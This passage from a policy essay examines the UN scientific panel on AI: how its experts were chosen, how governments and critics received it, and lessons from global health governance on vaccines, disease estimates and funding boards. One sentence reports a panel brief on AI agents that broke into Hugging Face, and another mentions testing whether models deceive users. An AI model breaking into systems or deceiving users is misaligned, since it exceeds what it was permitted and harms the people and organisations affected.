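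Panel members who have moved abroad can still know their home countries well. Tegawendé Bissyandé, for example, is a professor in Luxembourg and co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso. But a health ministry that wants an expert to explain or dispute a finding would get more help from someone who works nearby.

The panel has few members from the main AI safety hubs. Only two list a workplace in the San Francisco Bay Area or London: Silvio Savarese, of Salesforce and Stanford, and Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's rights at the London School of Economics. The panel is therefore a real alternative to one recruited through the hubs' networks, even though many of its members work in rich countries.

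### The dispute over who would choose the experts

During the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have a role in the panel, and richer countries opposed this. The Group of 77 (2025), the developing countries' bloc, proposed modeling the panel on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments would form a plenary and elect a leadership bureau, while independent scientists would do the work. The bloc also wanted the panel to be able to commission studies where research on developing countries was lacking.

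Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the bloc, describes a more modest aim in his article for the Council on Foreign Relations. He says the bloc wanted more involvement in nominations and a "tenuous link" through which governments could give administrative and governance guidance. The bloc may have reduced its demands during the talks. Oweke says richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence.

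| Stage in 2025 | Who would choose the experts | Governments' continuing role |
|---|---|---|
| Group of 77 proposal, February and March | States elect the bureau; scientists are selected on merit | A plenary of governments |
| First revised draft, May | A committee of 20, half elected by governments and half appointed by the Secretary-General | A plenary that meets twice a year and gives the panel input |
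| Second revised draft, June | The Secretary-General recommends a "closed list" for the General Assembly to appoint | One discussion a year with the co-chairs |
| Final resolution, August | The Secretary-General recommends a list for the General Assembly to appoint | Up to two discussions a year with the co-chairs |

The May compromise, described in CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, lasted only a few weeks. The June text, the UN General Assembly's draft *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), removed both the committee and the plenary. The Group of 77 said it could not support that draft, according to Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025). Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation, had a different objection. It considered the new process too centred on states and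 had wanted people outside government to help choose the experts.

In March, the Group of 77 called for clearly defined roles for states and scientists, to balance "political legitimacy and scientific credibility". Its argument from political legitimacy was that a government that helps set a panel's questions and elect its leaders has a stake in the answers and cannot dismiss them as easily as foreign.

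The case for keeping governments out is procedural. If a government has a say over the text, it can weaken an inconvenient finding, and readers may then suspect every cautious sentence. Bengio defended the final design on similar grounds at a July 2026 briefing. According to a machine transcript from the United Nations, he said that truth gets distorted when it mixes with preferences, and cited the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries.

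Oxford's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* had proposed a compromise: an advisory council could review the annual report and add footnotes, so that critics could record objections without changing the scientists' findings. The final resolution has no such council. It does require disclosure of conflicts of interest, which the June draft only encouraged, and it asks for donations to be public.

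The resolution also left the UN panel's rules of procedure undefined, which Oweke attributes to governments' failure to agree. The panel started without rules equivalent to those the IPCC's member governments set on conflicts of interest, decision-making and the approval of reports.

### How governments and critics received it

The General Assembly created the panel by consensus, but it appointed the members in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, according to the Inquirer. The other 74 UN members abstained or did not vote. The United States voted against the appointments. Its representative called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, as Euronews (2026) reported, and objected to the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the experts. She also refused to cede authority to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, so the panel's wider range of countries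 was part of the reason the American government distrusted it.

Developing countries were more welcoming. The Group of 77 (2026) endorsed the list, and Mexico praised its balance of disciplines and regions, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Ukraine abstained because of the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, a managing director at state-owned bank Sberbank. Britain said the panel's legitimacy depended on trust in its independence, rigour and integrity as well as its ability to reflect diverse perspectives, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

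These reactions came before the panel had written anything, so they measure support for its design. The preliminary report followed on 1 July. Maria Ressa, the other co-chair, said members had written it in about a month and a half. Guterres praised it as "independent science, drawn from every region", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). At the briefing, a Canadian journalist of Filipino background told the co-chairs that she had never felt so represented by a panel. Her remark shows that a panel's membership can matter to someone before she has assessed its findings.

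Tech Policy Press' *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* also welcomed the report, contrasting the panel with a recent G7 meeting of heads of state and technology executives. But other commentators soon questioned the panel's independence and priorities:

- Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, asked why frontier AI and catastrophic risk got more attention than the harms of existing systems. They noted that this emphasis matches the research of some of the panel's most prominent members.
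- Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected to a definition of AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act", because it leaves out the people who build them. He acknowledged that the report elsewhere blames harm mainly on design and deployment decisions.
- Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* argued that new data centres in poorer countries could still depend on American chips, cloud services and models.

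Tucker and colleagues also wanted the panel to publish its disagreements. Ressa had described the report as "the minimum we all agree on", although under its disclaimer no member has to endorse every point. A text limited to what nearly everyone accepts is hard to dismiss as one country's view. But readers cannot tell from it whether the members from Uganda and Brazil disagreed with the others about which risks mattered most.

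The argument continued in September, when the panel published a brief on the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) complained in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the brief treated a company's failure of oversight as a technical problem with the model. The brief did discuss legal liability, but mostly how difficult it is to apply to advanced AI. Adding members from more countries would not necessarily settle this dispute, which is about how to explain an incident.

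Virginia Dignum, one of the critics, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so she is not hostile to the idea. She and her co-authors work in Sweden, and their articles show what some specialists think, not how much ministries in Accra or Jakarta trust the report.

### Companies and donors

Four members work mainly for large American technology firms. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, Joëlle Barral works for Google DeepMind in Paris, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, and Savarese is Salesforce's chief scientist. They are listed under Ethiopia, France, Germany and Italy, so a count of nationalities would not show that they work for American firms. Tadesse is one of only three members with a clearly stated workplace in Africa.

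People who work at these companies know things that university researchers may not. They also have an interest in how the panel describes their employers' products. Four of the 40 members could not win a vote, but they might have more influence over a text that needs broad consensus, depending on how many objections it takes to remove a sentence. The panel's preliminary report does not specify that number.

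In September, when reporters asked about recent warnings of human extinction, Barral said that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. Readers might discount that because Barral is a Google DeepMind executive, but Ressa, a journalist and frequent critic of technology companies, also warned against treating AI risk as either extinction or nothing to worry about.

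Three days after that article appeared, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies it assessed. As a general safeguard, panel members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests and serve in a personal capacity. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, they have also promised not to take instructions from any government or other source.

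A financial tie does not prove that anyone changed a finding, but outsiders cannot judge the risk for themselves if interests are disclosed only to the UN. The preliminary report named the panel's donors without giving the amounts or conditions, and it included no declarations of individual members' interests. Tucker and colleagues said this was not evidence of capture, but asked for published declarations and a committee that could exclude members from topics where they have a conflict of interest.

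The critics' request goes further than the IPCC's practice of having a committee review confidential disclosures. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations of interests in a searchable public database. The UN panel could do the same without changing its membership, and that would probably do more to answer the critics than adding members from ten more countries.

### The climate panel's longer record

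The IPCC has reviewed climate science since 1988, and disputes about whose perspective counts are nearly as old. The best-known early dispute was over a ranking by the World Resources Institute, a Washington research group outside the IPCC, that placed India, China and Brazil among the countries most responsible for global warming. In 1991 Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain, of the Centre for Science and Environment in Delhi, attacked the ranking in *Global Warming in an Unequal World*.

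Agarwal and Narain objected mainly to how the institute shared out the oceans' and forests' capacity to absorb greenhouse gases. It had in effect credited each country in proportion to its emissions, whereas they wanted to do so in proportion to population. Suppose a rich country has 100 people and emits 80 tonnes, a poor one has 400 people and emits 20, and nature absorbs 50 of the 100 tonnes.

| | Rich country's net emissions | Poor country's net emissions |
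|---|---|---|
| Absorption shared by emissions | 40 tonnes | 10 tonnes |
| Absorption shared by population | 70 tonnes | 0 tonnes |

Both methods use the same measurements but make different assumptions about who has a right to a shared resource. A panel of excellent chemists could have checked every number in the ranking and still missed the assumption that mattered most to India. Agarwal and Narain noticed it without sitting on any panel, because they had their own institute and could publish. Their case therefore supports independent local research at least as much as seats on an international body.

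A later dispute inside the IPCC concerned a chapter for its 1995 assessment, in which economists put a much higher monetary value on a death in a rich country than on one in a poor country. Developing countries objected. The chapter kept the figures, but governments approved a summary stating that there was no consensus on how to value lives across countries. In this case, government review exposed a moral judgement that the economists had treated as technical.

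Government approval also has drawbacks. IPCC assessments take six or seven years, and Oweke writes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. An AI panel could not wait that long, but the IPCC's long cycle allows several rounds of review, which the UN panel's preliminary report could not have had.

The IPCC has gradually broadened its authorship. People from developing countries and former communist economies made up 37% of the authors selected for its fifth assessment, 44% for the sixth and about half for the seventh, now under way. But in *Patterns of authorship in the IPCC Working Group III report* (2016), Esteve Corbera and colleagues found that many of the fifth assessment's authors on cutting emissions had trained at American and British universities. They doubted that broader geographic participation had brought in as wide a range of views as people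 assumed.

The same could be true of the UN panel. Ressa said that differences between nations had not been the hardest part of the work, because scientists from every region looked at the same evidence and reached the same conclusions. They could have agreed because the evidence was clear, or because people with similar training tend to ask similar questions. Publishing the topics that members proposed, including those the panel dropped, would help outsiders judge which explanation is right.

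### What survey experiments show

The IPCC's history cannot show whether broader authorship made the public trust the panel more, because climate politics changed at the same time. Experiments can isolate the effect of one feature by randomly varying what people read about an institution.

In *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (2019), Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg gave people in four countries on different continents varying descriptions of how international bodies made decisions and what those decisions achieved. Both the process and the results affected how legitimate people considered the bodies. Fewer of the qualities they varied affected views of climate bodies than of economic ones, so the findings may not fully apply to AI.

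In experiments on domestic decisions, *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019), Peter Esaiasson and colleagues found that people's acceptance of a decision depended far more on whether they liked it than on how the authorities had reached it. If the same holds for AI panels, a government hoping to sell AI services abroad may be reluctant to accept a warning about its products, however diverse the panel that issued it.

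For *Elite Communication and the Popular Legitimacy of International Organizations* (2021), Dellmuth and Tallberg tested how praise and criticism affect people's views of international organisations in Germany, Britain and the United States. Messages from governments and civil society groups had more effect than messages from the organisations themselves, and criticism had more effect than praise. The American government's attack on the UN panel may therefore influence Americans more than Guterres's assurance that its science comes from every region.

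None of these three experiments varied the nationalities on a scientific panel. Researchers could test this by showing people in Ghana, India and the United States the same AI finding from one of three panels: twelve experts from California and London, twelve from twelve countries excluding the reader's own, or twelve from twelve countries including it. Comparing the last two would separate the appeal of a broad panel from the appeal of having a compatriot on it. They could also vary who paid for the panel and whether it called a popular product safe.

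The study would need about 1,600 people for each panel, or 4,800 in each country, to detect a rise in trust from 50% to 55%. The same people could also take part in the tests of funding and findings, because the researchers would assign each feature separately.

### Who trusts a broader panel

Broader membership probably raises trust among governments that earlier bodies left out. The Group of 77's welcome and Mexico's praise are some evidence of this, although the Group of 77 had negotiated the selection process and may have been endorsing the process as much as the members. The effect does not extend to every government. The United States objected partly because other countries might have influence, and Ukraine objected to one member.

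The specialists who criticised the preliminary report cared less about members' nationalities than about their financial interests, their methods and whose evidence they used. The general public's view is unknown. Most people have probably never heard of either panel, so the panels' membership can hardly do much to increase public trust.

Governments' later behaviour would be better evidence than their speeches. Researchers could count how often national AI strategies and laws rely on the UN panel's findings and on the International AI Safety Report, allowing for how long each has been available and which subjects it covers. If countries with no members on the UN panel, such as Ghana, used its work as readily as countries with members, the panel's breadth would matter more than having a compatriot on it. If only countries with members used its work, a 40-seat panel would fail to persuade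 most countries.

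## What global health shows about concentrated expertise

The UN Scientific Panel is less than two years old, so nobody can yet tell how much governments will rely on it. Similar disputes in global health go back decades. Poorer countries have argued with the laboratories, funders and statisticians of richer ones over who sets priorities, who produces the numbers and who gets the benefits. Some of those arguments led to new rules whose effects people can examine.

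### Indonesia's bird flu samples

For about fifty years, countries sent flu viruses to a network of laboratories coordinated by the World Health Organization (WHO). The laboratories tracked how the viruses changed and made strains available to vaccine manufacturers. The countries that sent the viruses had no guarantee of getting any vaccine.

In late 2006, Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu, which had hit the country hard. Fidler (2008), in *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*, traces the decision to news that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from a strain Indonesia had given to WHO. WHO also acknowledged attempts to patent modified versions of shared viruses without the supplying countries' consent. Indonesia objected to giving away samples used to make a vaccine it could not afford.

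The refusal gave Indonesia bargaining power because other countries needed its samples to track the virus, update diagnostic tests and prepare vaccines. Indonesia argued that it legally owned a virus found on its territory, much as it would own a rare plant under the Convention on Biological Diversity. Fidler considers Indonesia's general claim to sovereignty plausible, since no treaty then in force required countries to share flu samples. He is more sceptical of the comparison with plants, because the convention protects resources that people have tended and want to conserve, whereas the virus had spread into Indonesia and everyone wanted to get rid of it.

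WHO's member states passed a resolution in May 2007 calling for a vaccine stockpile and fairer sharing. Indonesia resumed some sharing that September, but *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic* (Garrett and Fidler, 2007) described the basic dispute as unresolved.

A different flu virus, H1N1, caused a pandemic in 2009. Affected countries shared their samples without asking for anything in return, and rich countries bought almost all the vaccine that manufacturers could produce. *Negotiating Equitable Access to Influenza Vaccines* (Fidler, 2010) points out that rich countries agreed to donate vaccine only after they learned that adults needed one dose instead of two and that the virus was fairly mild. The United States promised a tenth of its supply in September, then postponed the donation in October because of shortages at home. Indonesia was still the only country that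 had ever refused to share samples.

### From the flu framework to the Pandemic Agreement

In 2011 governments agreed on the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which requires manufacturers that want flu samples from the WHO network to sign a binding contract with WHO. *Equity in the Pandemic Treaty* explains that manufacturers typically promise to donate at least 10% of their vaccine production during a pandemic, or to reserve at least 10% for WHO at affordable prices. Manufacturers also make yearly payments that help countries prepare.

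WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* reports $350 million in contributions received, support for 86 countries and more than 100 signed contracts. Only 15 of the contracts are with vaccine manufacturers, according to *Balancing Innovation and Equity* (2025), whose two authors have ties to the vaccine industry.

WHO says it has secured commitments for about 11% of future pandemic flu vaccine production. *Balancing Innovation and Equity* cites estimates that the world could make 4.13 to 8.26 billion doses, and predicts that most H5N1 vaccines will require two doses per person. WHO's share would then be enough for roughly 230 to 450 million people, while Africa alone has about 1.5 billion.

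Even that amount might not arrive. During the COVID-19 pandemic, 104 countries banned or limited exports of vaccines and their ingredients. A 2019 article in the *Milbank Quarterly*, summarised in *Discussing the Drawbacks of the Implementation of Access and Benefit Sharing*, concluded that the framework would probably secure virus samples but was highly unlikely to secure the promised benefits for countries in need. The framework's contracts also cover physical samples but not genetic sequences, which fall outside its definition of biological materials (*Navigating the policy landscape*). This gap matters more now that manufacturers can design some vaccines from a sequence alone.

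COVID-19 renewed demand for a broader agreement. By the end of 2021, 75% of people in wealthy countries had received two vaccine doses, while in some of the poorest countries fewer than 2% had received one. WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025) describes the agreement's fixed share of vaccine production as one of developing countries' key requests.

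| | 2011 flu framework | 2025 Pandemic Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogens | Flu viruses that could cause a pandemic | Any pathogen that could cause a pandemic, as the annex defines it |
| Genetic sequences | Outside the contracts for samples | Included |
| Production for WHO | Typically at least 10%, donated or at affordable prices | A target of 20%, with at least 10% donated |
| Status | In use, but never tested in a pandemic | Not yet open for signature |

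The agreement (WHO, 2025) applies these targets to "participating" manufacturers. If one of them made 100 million doses, it would aim to provide WHO with 20 million, at least 10 million of them free. But governments cannot sign the agreement until they adopt an annex on how to share pathogens and benefits. They missed their first deadline, and on 22 May 2026 they gave themselves another year.

Negotiators have two competing models. The Africa Group wants countries to keep control of their samples and raw data, and manufacturers to accept binding terms before getting access. The European Union would connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) notes that both include binding contracts, so the dispute is about when obligations begin and how detailed they are. More than 80 countries have proposed standard contracts.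 The EU worries that full obligations on early research would slow it and encourage companies to avoid the system.

Indonesia now speaks for a group of developing countries. In September 2026, it rejected the charge that its approach was too transactional, saying there was nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side had committed to (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). In November, Algeria warned on behalf of the Africa Group that a system of "access by design and benefit by convenience" would not earn trust (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). The annex was still unfinished on 13 November, when WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the new goal.

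Some supporters of fairer access think the negotiators are relying on the wrong source of power. James Love, of the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International, argues that control over samples gives countries little reliable leverage because manufacturers can often get the same pathogen elsewhere (Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*). The Zika outbreak supports his argument. In 2016 Brazil's laws on biological resources held up access to its samples, but the virus soon reached Puerto Rico, where American government researchers could collect it easily. *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens* reports that this made the negotiations with Brazil unnecessary.

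Love proposes that governments enforce sharing when a manufacturer applies to sell its product, since they control market approval. Pakistan replied to the general point in November, saying that a pathogen can be available somewhere without access to it being timely, lawful and traceable. This is fair for the first weeks of an outbreak, when any delay can lead to deaths, but the argument weakens as the disease spreads.

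### The research money that went elsewhere

In 1990 the Commission on Health Research for Development, an independent group whose members came mostly from developing countries, calculated that the world had spent about $30 billion on health research in 1986. Only $1.6 billion of that, about 5%, went specifically to the health problems of developing countries, which accounted for 93% of the years of life lost to preventable deaths worldwide.

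Research spending for each year of life lost would have been more than 200 times higher in rich countries if the remaining $28.4 billion had all served the other 7%. The actual gap was smaller, because much of that money went to basic biology or to diseases such as cancer that also kill people in poor countries.

In the late 1990s the Global Forum for Health Research, based in Geneva, popularised a simpler version, the "10/90 gap", meaning that about 10% of research money went to the conditions responsible for 90% of the world's disease. The slogan was easy to remember but was never a precise measurement. Critics added that many people in poor countries needed clinics and vaccines more than new research, because they were dying of illnesses, such as measles, that could already be prevented cheaply.

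Besides wanting rich countries to spend more, the commission urged every country to develop its own research programme. It also urged developing countries to spend at least 2% of their health budgets on research. Local researchers could then work out which problems mattered most and whether a treatment from abroad would work in their own clinics.

The Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative began in 2003, and its founders included public research bodies from Brazil, India and Kenya. It later helped develop fexinidazole, the first pill-only treatment for sleeping sickness, and tested it mainly in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Before fexinidazole, many patients needed injections or infusions in hospital.

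The overall distribution of money changed less. John-Arne Røttingen and colleagues estimated in the *Lancet* in 2013 that the world spent $240 billion on health research in 2009, and that about 1% of such spending went to neglected diseases. Neglected diseases are a narrower category than all the health problems of developing countries, so the share did not necessarily fall from 5% to 1%. But 1% of $240 billion is only $2.4 billion, so there was clearly no large shift. The US government and the Gates Foundation have also provided much of the money for neglected diseases, so American funders set many of the priorities.

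The commission compared research with deaths, but nobody has a comparable measure of harm from AI, so nobody can calculate how poorly safety spending matches that harm. In the survey of safety datasets described earlier, 78% were entirely in English, which about a fifth of the world's people speak. Those figures could easily be turned into an AI version of the slogan, but they compare research with the number of speakers rather than with harm.

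### Disease estimates from Seattle

Measures of harm can concentrate authority too. According to a 2021 WHO assessment, about four in ten deaths worldwide go unregistered, and in Africa about nine in ten. Researchers fill the gaps with statistical models. Suppose a country records the cause of only 20% of its deaths. A model estimates the rest using surveys, data from neighbouring countries and factors such as income, and those estimates may influence which diseases donors pay to fight.

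The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) has become a leading producer of these estimates. It opened at the University of Washington in Seattle in 2007 with $105 million from the Gates Foundation. Its director, Christopher Murray, had previously worked at WHO. The institute leads the Global Burden of Disease study, which covers hundreds of diseases and injuries in nearly every country.

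Its numbers sometimes differed sharply from WHO's. In 2012 Murray and colleagues estimated that malaria had killed 1.24 million people in 2010, while WHO had estimated 655,000. Much of the disagreement was about adult deaths. Much of the data came from interviews with relatives of the dead, and WHO's experts doubted that such interviews could reliably distinguish malaria from other fevers. A health minister deciding how to divide money between bed nets and antibiotics had no easy way to tell who was right.

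WHO did not endorse the large set of estimates that IHME published later that year, partly because it had not seen enough of the data and methods to check them. Governments complained that they could find a foreign institute's estimate in a leading journal, and sometimes in a donor's plans, without having had a real chance to correct it. The study listed hundreds of co-authors from about 50 countries, but IHME ran the models in Seattle.

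WHO consults governments before it publishes estimates about their countries. In 2000 a report that Murray had worked on ranked the world's health systems and placed Brazil 125th. Brazil and others protested, and WHO strengthened its practice of consultation. Consultation can correct mistakes, but it also gives governments a chance to obstruct. In 2022 India objected to WHO's estimate that the pandemic had caused 4.7 million excess deaths there by the end of 2021, about ten times the official COVID-19 toll. The dispute delayed publication for months. An institute outside WHO can publish figures that a government does not want released.

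Experts and institutions tried several remedies:

- In 2016 a group that WHO had convened, with IHME's participation, published the GATHER guidelines. They ask anyone who produces global health estimates to disclose their data sources, methods and computer code.
- IHME expanded its network of outside collaborators, who now number more than 10,000. They can suggest data and challenge results.
- In India, IHME worked with the government's medical research council and the Public Health Foundation of India on estimates for each state, which came out in 2017.
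- WHO and IHME signed an agreement in 2018 to work more closely together.

The Indian project went furthest in sharing control, because national institutions helped lead the work and could use the results to advise state governments. GATHER's disclosure requirements made criticism easier, but few health ministries have the staff and computers to rerun a model of this size. In the terms used for AI testing, disclosure gives outsiders some ability to question the design but does not give them the infrastructure.

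Competition may have helped as much as any of these measures. WHO continued to publish its own estimates, and both organisations revised their malaria methods. For 2019, IHME estimated about 640,000 malaria deaths and WHO about 560,000. The gap between their estimates had shrunk from nearly 90% to about 15%. Two estimates that use much of the same data can still share an error, but a large difference between them at least shows readers that the figure is uncertain.

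As a country registers more of its deaths, researchers can check disease estimates against what happened. They have no similar record for checking estimates of AI catastrophe, such as a forecast that an AI system might help someone cause a pandemic.

### Equal blocs of votes at the Global Fund

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria began in 2002 and has distributed more than $60 billion. Its board has 20 votes, split equally between two blocs. The donor bloc has eight seats for donor governments or groups of governments, one for the private sector and one for private foundations. The other bloc has seven seats for regions of developing countries, two for non-governmental organisations and one for people living with or affected by the diseases. Recipient governments therefore hold seven of the 20 votes.

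The board tries to reach consensus. If it can't, a proposal needs two-thirds of the members present in each bloc. When all 20 attend, that means seven votes out of ten on both sides:

| Donor bloc in favour | Recipient and civil society bloc in favour | Total in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 16 | Fails |
| 6 | 10 | 16 | Fails |
| 7 | 7 | 14 | Passes |

If all ten donors voted to move money from malaria to tuberculosis, they would need four more votes under an ordinary two-thirds rule. Under the Global Fund's rule, they would need seven votes from the other bloc, so four of its members could stop them. Donors have the same protection against proposals that would commit them to policies they oppose.

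It is hard to tell whether this has changed many decisions, because the board rarely has to count votes and a bloc's power to reject a proposal may deter others from making it. In November 2004 the United States reportedly wanted to postpone a new round of grants, but the board decided to go ahead. That suggests the largest donor could not dictate the outcome, although other donors also supported the grants.

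Recipients can help decide how to divide the fund's money, but no board vote can make a donor contribute. In November 2011 the board met in Accra and cancelled a round of grants because donors had not provided enough money. In 2025 the fund cut grants it had already approved by $1.43 billion. Later that year donors pledged about $11.3 billion for the next three years, short of the $18 billion target.

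Delegates also need help to prepare for board meetings. The political scientist Garrett Wallace Brown, who studied the board's first years, found that it fell short of its ideal of equal deliberation, in part because donors had influence beyond their votes. African countries receive most of the fund's money but have only two seats, each of which represents more than 20 governments. These countries later set up an office in Addis Ababa to help their delegates analyse proposals and agree on positions. Donor delegates could already get this help from large ministries.

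A board of developers' countries and users' countries could use the Global Fund's rule to choose which harms to test for or which languages to fund first. The rule would be a bad way to decide whether a model can help someone make a weapon, because that is a question of fact. The International Network could not adopt the rule as it stands, because Kenya would be alone in the second bloc.

### What poorer countries hold that others need

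Many poorer countries have languages, local knowledge and data labellers that AI developers want, but these give them less leverage than Indonesia had with a virus that vaccine makers wanted. Anyone can copy Hausa text once it is online, which makes it more like a virus's genetic sequence than a physical sample. Developers can also hire speakers who live abroad, as Canada's institute did when it tested models in Telugu.

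Some African researchers have tried to attach conditions anyway. Lawyers at the University of Pretoria and Strathmore University in Nairobi helped create the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, which gives users in developing countries easier terms and asks others to share benefits. A licence like this can work for a new, carefully recorded dataset with no good substitute, but it can do little about text companies have already collected. It is also hard to prove that a model learned from a particular dataset, and Love raises a similar problem with tracing vaccines back to a sequence.

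His alternative may suit AI better, because a health ministry can make local-language tests a condition of buying a model. If Ghana alone demanded them, a developer might give up the small sale. A joint demand from all the African Union's members would be harder to ignore, much as pooled purchasing helps poorer countries get lower vaccine prices.

Rich countries also have a selfish reason to care about disease surveillance in poor ones, because an outbreak in Jakarta can reach London within days. They have less reason to care about lending software that wrongly rejects traders in Nairobi. Poorer countries can rely less on this self-interest for harms of that kind, and need stronger regulators at home.

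### Visibility, ownership and speed

Vaccine inequality was easy to see because newspapers could print the share of people vaccinated in each country. Harm from AI is harder to notice, since a patient who gets bad advice from a chatbot may blame the illness, and a death certificate would not mention the chatbot. Global health's experience suggests that poorer countries would gain from recording such harm themselves, as Indian institutions now do for disease. If one institute in San Francisco or London produced the first worldwide estimates, everyone else might spend years arguing for access to its methods.

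Companies own the technology in both fields, but AI test results are easier to share than vaccine. When vaccine is scarce, a dose sent to Ghana is one that London does not get, which explains why governments broke their promises in 2009. Britain's institute could send Ghana its findings on a medical model and still have them. An agreement to share non-sensitive AI test results should therefore be easier to keep than the flu framework. Sharing computing power would be more like sharing vaccine, because two teams can't use the same chips at the same time.

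The pace of change is less encouraging. More than four years passed between Indonesia's refusal and the flu framework. Governments decided in December 2021 to negotiate the Pandemic Agreement, and will have taken more than five years if they finish the annex in May 2027. An AI treaty would therefore do better to leave out particular tests and settle who receives test results, how soon, and who may choose new tests, since these questions change more slowly than the models.

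Under the flu framework, manufacturers make their commitments before a pandemic starts, which is worth copying. In 2009, by contrast, WHO had to ask for donations after rich countries had reserved the vaccine. Governments that want warnings about a dangerous model, or help after an AI-assisted cyberattack, would do better to agree on terms beforehand.

### The argument that the analogy fails

A defender of the small group could accept this history and deny that it applies to frontier AI. Dangerous viruses can emerge almost anywhere, so the world needs laboratories and cooperation almost everywhere, but the most capable AI models come from a few companies in a few countries. Evaluators don't need a sample from Indonesia to find out whether a model can deceive its users. In addition, AI safety institutes mostly measure things, whereas global health institutions mostly distribute money and medicine,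 and recipients have an obvious claim to a say in that.

This argument is fairly convincing for tests of weapons knowledge or hacking, but much weaker for deployment risks, where evaluators do need something from Ghana or Kenya. It also doesn't account for IHME, which measures things too. The dispute over its malaria estimates was about facts, but outsiders still had good reason to want the data, the code and a chance to object.

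Secrecy weakens the analogy further. WHO wanted as many qualified laboratories as possible to study bird flu, while a detailed account of how a model helped to design a pathogen could help someone do harm. But global health has also dealt with material too dangerous to share widely. Since smallpox was eradicated, only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, have had international permission to keep the live virus. A WHO committee with members from every region reviews proposed research on the virus, and WHO teams inspect both laboratories for safety.

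Smallpox is probably the closest health parallel to the riskiest AI tests, because very few people handle the virus but many countries have a say in the oversight. The arrangement is hard to copy for AI because governments control both smallpox laboratories, while private companies own most frontier models. The two governments also agreed to inspections, and no international body has permission to inspect an AI developer.
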